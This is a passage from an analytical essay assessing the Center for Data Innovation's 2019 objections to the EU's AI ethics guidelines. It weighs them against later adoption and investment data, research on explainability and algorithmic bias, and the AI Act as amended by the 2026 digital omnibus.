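Using the index to argue that regulation hurts Europe is partly circular, since its authors gave the EU the lowest mark for regulatory barriers to data, chiefly because of the GDPR. They did check that leaving this indicator out would not change the ranking for data.

They explain Europe's weak funding by the size of its deals. Only 1 per cent of deals for EU start-ups in 2018 were Series C rounds, a later stage at which companies usually raise at least $10 million, compared with 5 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in China. The technology news site VentureBeat quoted Chivot's comment on the report that there was "a clear disconnect" between Europe's talent and its development and adoption of AI. Chivot wanted policies to retain talent, turn research into products, help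 companies grow and make data easier to use. In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, an update written without Chivot, Castro (2021) found that the EU was still falling behind.

### Trust and tone

The claim that ethics slows adoption depends on how trust affects adoption, and the Center for Data Innovation's February submission contains two views of this that are hard to reconcile. The Center disputed the idea that user trust would make Europe competitive, doubting that trust "beyond a baseline level" makes much difference to adoption. It argued that what matters is how innovative, good, cheap, effective and varied AI applications are. But it also objected to the draft's negative tone, warning that unfounded claims of harm would damage trust and acceptance and so slow adoption. It feared that European students would avoid careers in AI if people "demonized" its developers. In April, Chivot likewise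 predicted that pessimism would "breed more opposition" to using AI.

The baseline can reconcile the two. If people refuse a technology they distrust, but choose on price and quality once they trust it enough, then extra trust wins no customers, while a loss of trust can still drive them away. This is plausible, but it only partly supports the Center's position. If Europeans are well above the baseline, a gloomy document for practitioners is unlikely to push them below it. If they are close to it, preventing scandals and reassuring users matter a good deal, which is a reason to have ethics guidelines. The Center did not say where the baseline lies, so nobody can test which case applies.

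The Center's only evidence was "past studies" that found similar levels of consumer trust in the EU and the United States, despite Europe's stricter privacy law. It named none of them, so readers cannot check which technologies they covered or when. Even if the finding is right, it concerns whether strict law raises trust, not whether trust raises use. It also leaves open the possibility that Europeans would trust technology less if the law were weaker.

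The August report includes surveys that bear more directly on tone. In China, 24 per cent of people had at least one negative feeling about what AI would mean for their work, compared with 51 per cent in the United States and a range from 53 per cent in Spain to 65 per cent in France. Chinese companies also used AI more, as Chivot would expect. But 53 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI would eliminate their job within ten years, about twice the share in the United States, France or Germany. Evidently they could believe in serious harms and still welcome the technology, perhaps because 91 per cent also expected it to create new jobs. These results support the Center's request for more examples of benefits better than they support its wish for fewer warnings.

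Surveys taken at one moment also can't show whether distrust or low adoption came first. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot suggested that Europeans might be less enthusiastic because they had had fewer good experiences with AI at work, which would make low adoption a cause of the distrust. They described the trends as "correlations, not causes". To show that tone matters, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give some of them a text about risks and see whether they later use AI less.

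Elsewhere in the report, the authors argued that China's merging of civilian and military technology creates distrust abroad, and that Chinese firms will lose market share as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the view that trust does not win customers, unless Chinese firms have fallen below the baseline. In that case, being trusted might give European companies an advantage over Chinese rivals, though not over American ones.

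### Company use of AI, 2021–2026

According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, the share of EU companies using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20.0 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 points of that rise came in the last year, after the AI Act had entered into force. Europe's emphasis on ethics therefore did not stop adoption from growing, though it may have slowed it. The figures do not show that the rules helped either, since AI tools also became much better in those years.

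Differences within the EU are more revealing, because the ethics guidelines, the GDPR and the AI Act are the same in every member state. In 2025, 42.0 per cent of companies in Denmark used AI, 37.8 per cent in Finland and 35.0 per cent in Sweden, but only 8.4 per cent in Poland and 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Common rules cannot explain the eightfold difference between Denmark and Romania. They could still have slowed adoption in every country, but only a comparison with similar economies outside the EU could show this.

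In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that small and medium-sized enterprises lagged behind larger ones in every country covered. This supports the concern behind Chivot's December 2019 remark to Euractiv, quoted by ITIF, that only 20 per cent of such firms showed "digital intensity". That figure measures general digitisation, not AI, and does not show whether debates on ethics had distracted anyone from improving it. Colajanni also found that AI use goes with higher labour productivity, using a regression that removes lasting differences between the units compared. Chivot was therefore probably right that adoption matters economically, although this association does not prove that AI caused the gains.

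Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also asks companies why they do not use AI. Among those that had considered it, 70.31 per cent cited a lack of expertise, 53.61 per cent legal uncertainty and only 17.79 per cent that AI was not useful to them, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI. The figure for legal uncertainty is the best recent support for Chivot, but it concerns law, and she approved of the guidelines because they were not law. If anything, it strengthens the complaint about vague wording, since a company unsure of its obligations may decide to wait.

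These statistics depend heavily on which companies are counted. Euronews (2026) reports that only 10.51 per cent of companies with 50 to 249 employees lacked expertise, 6.38 per cent had technical problems such as incompatible equipment, and 5.67 per cent found AI too expensive. These appear to be shares of all companies of that size, including those that already use AI or have never considered it. Denmark and Finland, where use is highest, are also among the countries where companies most often lack expertise, perhaps because more companies there have tried to use AI and learned what expertise it requires.

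A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 likewise found that cost and skill shortages hold back wider use. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42 per cent of the small and medium-sized companies surveyed used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps organise and supervise work. This figure is not comparable with Eurostat's 20 per cent because it uses a broader definition. Most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

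Such surveys show which obstacles managers notice, but they are worse at detecting the effect Chivot had in mind. A manager who is wary of AI after years of alarming headlines may never hire AI experts, and would then truthfully answer that the company lacks expertise.

### Investment since 2019

Europe remains far behind the United States in money and computing. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, puts AI venture capital in 2023 at $8 billion in the EU, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. The August 2019 report gave totals for venture capital and private equity over 2017 and 2018 of $2.8 billion, $13.5 billion and $16.9 billion respectively. The definitions differ, and the UK has since left the EU, but the American lead over Europe appears to have grown while China's shrank. Europe trails the United States in venture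 capital by more than it trails China, although the Euronews headline was about Europe losing to China.

The United States and China are well ahead of Europe in developing AI models. Davies (2025), in *Which country is winning the race to be the world's AI leader?*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that American organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations three. In the same year the United States added 5.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity and the EU added 1.6, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The UK, which is not subject to the AI Act, added 0.2 gigawatts, no more per head than the EU. One year in one country is limited evidence, but it suggests that being outside the EU's rules is not enough to attract data centres.

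Chivot's description of Europe's position has therefore held up better than the explanation Chivot gave for it. Csernatoni blames fragmented markets, a shortage of venture capital for risky investments, and dependence on foreign cloud companies far more than regulation. But Csernatoni also thinks that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters entrepreneurs and investors before they begin. This is close to Chivot's point about tone, applied to investors instead of the public. Csernatoni's view is an expert judgement that the investment totals cannot confirm, because they do not include companies that were never founded.

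### Does Europe have to lead in AI to shape its ethics?

Chivot and Castro wrote in Euronews that Europe would be "severely limited" in shaping the ethics of AI if it did not lead in developing and adopting it. Data protection is an obvious counterexample. Europe produced few of the large internet companies, yet the Joint Research Centre noted in 2018 that the GDPR was already inspiring similar approaches elsewhere. The Center's August report says that the drafters of China's 2018 standard on personal information meant it to be more permissive than the GDPR, so they too were using the European law as a reference point.

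Europe's influence in that case came from its customers. A foreign company that wants to sell to hundreds of millions of Europeans has to follow European rules, and may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Csernatoni uses the common term for this, the "Brussels effect". But it works best for binding law, and a company could ignore the ethics guidelines and still sell in Europe. The Commission therefore had to rely on persuasion to promote them. AFP (2019) reported in *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* that the Commission planned to work with "like-minded partners" such as Japan, Canada and Singapore.

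A large market does not guarantee success either. By 2025 Csernatoni found the AI Act "struggling to set a global standard", as pressure from the United States and industry pushed the EU towards looser rules. The February submission has a more careful version of Chivot's claim, that it is "much easier" for leaders to influence AI ethics. That version is compatible with both the spread of the GDPR and the difficulties of the AI Act.

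## Comparison with human decisions: explanations, human review and oversight of harm

The last two problems on the February submission's list depend on how algorithms compare with the people who would otherwise make the same decisions, not on market figures.

People are often turned down for jobs, loans and college places without learning why. The Center for Data Innovation argues that human decisions are often less accurate, more arbitrary and more biased than algorithmic ones, and that people are more like "black boxes" than algorithms are. In its view, a rule that requires explanations or human review only for algorithmic decisions therefore puts the heavier burden on what is often the better method. It predicts that companies will respond by using simpler, less accurate models or going back to human staff, and that the people the rule was meant to protect will get worse decisions. Chivot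 and Castro used the same argument against parts of the GDPR in May 2019.

The submission cites no studies for the claim that algorithms decide better than people, though some exist. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated that an algorithm choosing which defendants in New York City to release before trial could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. This is good evidence about one well-designed system, but a rejected applicant cannot use it to judge whether the system that rejected them works well.

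Some human decisions do come with reasons, so the claim that people rarely explain themselves is only partly right. Judges give reasons for their judgments, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. American lenders must give refused applicants the specific reasons, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Under EU equality law, once a rejected candidate presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, which is hard to do without giving reasons. But many employers and colleges can still reject applicants without explanation, and, as the Center observed, these duties mostly arise after a decision.

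Even where standards for people and algorithms differ, making them equal could mean asking more of people instead of less of algorithms. Chivot and Castro partly accepted this, since they wanted rules on explanation and oversight, such as a right to appeal credit decisions, to apply whether a person or an algorithm decides.

One reason to treat algorithms differently from people is that a bank's model repeats the same mistake for every applicant in the same position, while loan officers make different mistakes. But an auditor can run thousands of test applications through a model, changing one detail at a time, which is impossible with a loan officer. The comparison therefore supports checking algorithms' results at least as much as it supports leaving the algorithms alone.

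### Source code and trade secrets

The Center defined transparency as disclosure of an algorithm's code or data. It warned that if companies had to publish their software, competitors would copy it and investment in research would fall.

The warning is reasonable, but the expert group had not proposed this. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines* defined transparency as reducing "information asymmetry" and asked for systems that auditors could examine. Auditors can inspect code in confidence. The draft also said that individuals might request evidence of the "baseline parameters and instructions" behind a decision, which is vague enough to worry a company with trade secrets. The final version added that auditability does not necessarily mean that information about business models and intellectual property must always be openly available.

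The EU's Court of Justice addressed the same problem under the GDPR in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be adequate. A company that claims this information is a trade secret must disclose it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Source code would be of little use to most applicants. It would help them more to know, for example, that a slightly higher income would have changed the result.

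### Explanations and accuracy

The Center's objection to explainability is harder to answer. It argued that some of the most accurate algorithms cannot easily be explained, and that a duty to explain would therefore push companies towards worse ones. Chivot and Castro made the same objection to the GDPR's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who described the best learning algorithms as "completely opaque" even to experts.

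The expert group's draft partly supported the Center's argument. The group wrote that a trustworthy system must allow people to understand why it behaved as it did, but called this "still an open challenge" for neural networks. The law firm Reed Smith wrote in its commentary *Why are the AI Ethics Guidelines important?* (2019) that many responses to the consultation also mentioned the difficulty of full explainability.

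The group relaxed the explanation requirement in the final version. It acknowledged the trade-off with accuracy and accepted that an explanation is not always possible, so other measures, such as traceability and auditing, may be needed instead. How much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. This is close to the Center's request to require explanations only where accuracy is not more important.

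Later research suggests that the trade-off is often small or absent in the decisions that worry people most. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that simple models often perform as well as opaque ones on structured data with meaningful variables. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, found no strict trade-off when they compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine learning models on 20 sets of tabular data, the kind that lenders use. Neural networks have a much clearer advantage with images and speech, so the Center's worry applies more to a system that looks for tumours in scans than to one that scores loan applications.

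Even if explainability reduces accuracy, an explainable model can do less harm than an opaque one if its explanations help people overturn enough errors. In an invented example, a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions. An opaque model gets 800 of them wrong and an explainable one gets 1,000 wrong. If explanations allow applicants to overturn a quarter of the explainable model's errors, 750 remain. If nobody can overturn the opaque model's errors, the explainable model does less harm, counting each error equally. The break-even rate is 20 per cent, since overturning 200 of the 1,000 errors leaves 800.

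The result depends on two assumptions. Applicants might get some of the opaque model's errors corrected by sending in their papers again. If they get 10 per cent corrected, 720 remain, and applicants must overturn more than 28 per cent of the explainable model's errors for it to do better. Applicants are also unlikely to challenge a loan they should not have received. If only half of the explainable model's errors are wrongful refusals, applicants must overturn 40 per cent of those for it to break even as before. Explanations can therefore make up for lower accuracy, but only if people use them and the bank then changes its decisions. A general explanation of how the system works, which is all that Chivot and Castro wanted the law to require, would probably lead to fewer successful challenges than one that gave the reason for a particular refusal.

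The Center also argued that requiring explainability would reduce investment in AI and so slow research into explainability. It preferred public research, citing a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. But the requirement could as easily speed up research into explainability, since companies that have to explain their systems have a reason to pay for better methods.

### Human review

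Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Chivot and Castro wanted the EU to remove the broad right to human review that follows from this. They argued that a company that automates its decisions must keep a second, manual process for everyone who opts out. Reviewers need more time and expertise when the system is more complex. EU guidance adds to the cost by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

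They somewhat overstated the article's scope in writing that the right applies "whenever companies use AI to make a decision about individuals". The article does not cover film recommendations, because their effects are not significant enough, or decisions in which a person has a real say, because those are not solely automated. However, the Court of Justice extended its reach in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

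Human review adds work, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. The bank in the invented example would have to review only the files of applicants who object, not all 10,000. A reviewer also does not always need to understand the model. For example, a payslip is enough to show that the system has recorded an applicant's income wrongly.

It is less certain that review makes decisions better. A reviewer who always agrees with the machine adds only expense, and one who overrules it freely can bring back the human bias that the machine was supposed to remove. Chivot and Castro were right that human review does not guarantee fairness. But that is more a reason to improve review than to go without it, because the person affected may have information that the bank and its model lack.

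The Center wanted scrutiny to depend on how serious a decision is. The expert group had already proposed a similar approach in its draft, with "more or earlier human intervention" for systems that have a greater effect on society. The remaining disagreement was over whether the use of AI should itself be a reason for scrutiny.

### Bias

The Center accused the group of portraying AI as inherently biased and human decisions as unbiased, but the draft does not support this accusation. The group wrote that data about human behaviour may contain misjudgements and errors, and that AI can help people notice their own biases and make "less biased decisions". The Center made the same point, so at most it was objecting to the draft's emphasis.

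The Center's stronger argument was that people can find and correct bias in an algorithm. It wanted critics to ask whether the next version of a system had fixed the problems in the first. The Center said such fixes had happened in "virtually all identified cases in the marketplace", but it did not name any.

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems were using to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for future illness. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers and the manufacturer found that they could greatly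 reduce the bias by changing what the algorithm predicted.

So the Center was right that such biases can be corrected, probably more easily than a doctor's prejudices. But the algorithm was already widely used, and finding the problem took outside researchers with access to its predictions and the patients' records. Even if most identified biases are corrected, that is no evidence about the ones nobody has identified.

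### The oversight that Chivot preferred

Chivot was not against all oversight. The texts of 2019 contain an alternative, although it is spread across documents with different signatories.

The Center argued in February that existing law covered most uses of AI. In June, Chivot agreed with the expert group that policymakers should examine existing law before making new laws, and added that this should include examining the harm the GDPR does to AI.

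The Center proposed algorithmic accountability in place of transparency and explainability. An operator would use a variety of controls to verify that a system works as intended, and to identify and correct harmful outcomes. One advantage over a duty to explain is that a company can test the results of a model that nobody fully understands. But the operator checks the system against its own intentions, and a lender may intend only to make a profit. The requirement to identify and correct harmful outcomes is meant to address this, but the Center did not say who decides what is harmful or what happens if the operator makes little effort to find harm.

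The Center placed responsibility on operators because AI is a multipurpose tool and its developers cannot always control how others use it. This is sensible for a general tool but works less well if a small firm buys recruitment software that has learned to score women lower. The firm can stop using the software, but only the developer can repair it.

Chivot preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory ones and suggested giving companies that carry them out some protection from liability, for instance "the presumption of no ill-intent". The incentive is a good idea, since a company may otherwise fear that its own assessment will become evidence against it. But the suggested protection is small, because EU law prohibits indirect discrimination even when it is unintentional, and a presumption of good intentions would be no defence there. Voluntary assessments also tend to attract the companies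 that need them least.

Chivot and Castro's position is better described as technology-neutral than as a general preference for sector-specific rules. In the June statement, Chivot welcomed the group's warning against "cumulative regulatory interventions at the sectoral level" and its preference for broad principles. The Center's request for industry-specific examples in the guidelines was not a request for sector-specific rules. The closest thing to evidence of such a preference is the right to appeal credit decisions, but Chivot and Castro cited it to illustrate rules based on the seriousness of a decision.

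### The AI Act at the end of 2026

The EU chose binding rules specific to AI. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone has been treated unfairly, for example when applying for a job or a public benefit. The Commission considers existing law "insufficient" to deal with this problem and gives it as a reason to regulate. Chivot and Castro also started from the opacity of AI systems, but treated it as a reason not to demand explanations.

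The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for certain others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. This comes fairly close to matching scrutiny to how serious the potential harm is, except that the duties apply only to systems that use AI.

| Subject | Position in the 2019 texts | AI Act | Applies from |
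|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of people | No blanket ban, though China's scheme is an abuse | Social scoring banned; scoring of exams and credit is high-risk | February 2025 for the ban; December 2027 for the high-risk duties |
| Disclosure of AI interaction | Delete; it presupposes that AI is risky | Compulsory unless the use of AI is obvious | August 2026 |
| Human involvement | Remove the broad right to human review | People must be able to oversee and override high-risk systems | December 2027 |
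| Explanations | Basic information about the system and its data | Right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Tied to the high-risk category |
| Assessments | Voluntary, with some protection from liability | Compulsory for high-risk systems | December 2027 |

Some of these rules are less strict than they appear. The ban on social scoring still allows school marks and credit ratings, which the Center had wanted to protect. The human oversight rule does not generally require a person to check each decision. Many providers of high-risk systems may carry out the compulsory assessment themselves. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and does not entitle anyone to source code.

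The dates in the table reflect an amending law, the "digital omnibus" on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) notes that the duties, including human oversight, did not change. The omnibus did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission counts this as one new prohibition, while Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts two.

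The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The complaint that companies could not tell what the guidelines required now also applied to binding law. The presumption of compliance resembles the reward that Chivot wanted for voluntary assessments, but it is more useful because it concerns compliance rather than intent.

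The omnibus also reduced the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules by moving to a "sectoral approach", as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes it. This fits the warning against cumulative rules that Chivot welcomed in June 2019. Critics of the Act wanted much more. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has gained time without fixing the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

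### Did the guidelines become "backdoor regulation"?

The guidelines influenced the law. When the final version came out, FERMA, the European federation of risk managers, said it could shape future legislation. The European Commission later described its White Paper of February 2020, which prepared the ground for the AI Act, as "largely inspired" by the expert group's work. The Act's preamble refers to the guidelines and their seven principles. The Center deserves some credit for doubting that the guidelines would remain purely voluntary.

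The Center feared that authorities would penalise companies for not following the voluntary guidelines. Instead, binding rules came through the legislative process: the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended and adopted it. The Act also keeps the guidelines voluntary. Its preamble describes their seven principles as non-binding and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

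The Center's fear applies better to the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission has not yet requested official standards for these models and points their developers to the code. A developer that declines to sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, so the code has some of the influence that the Center expected the guidelines to have. However, the duties still come from the Act, and refusing to sign the code is not an offence.
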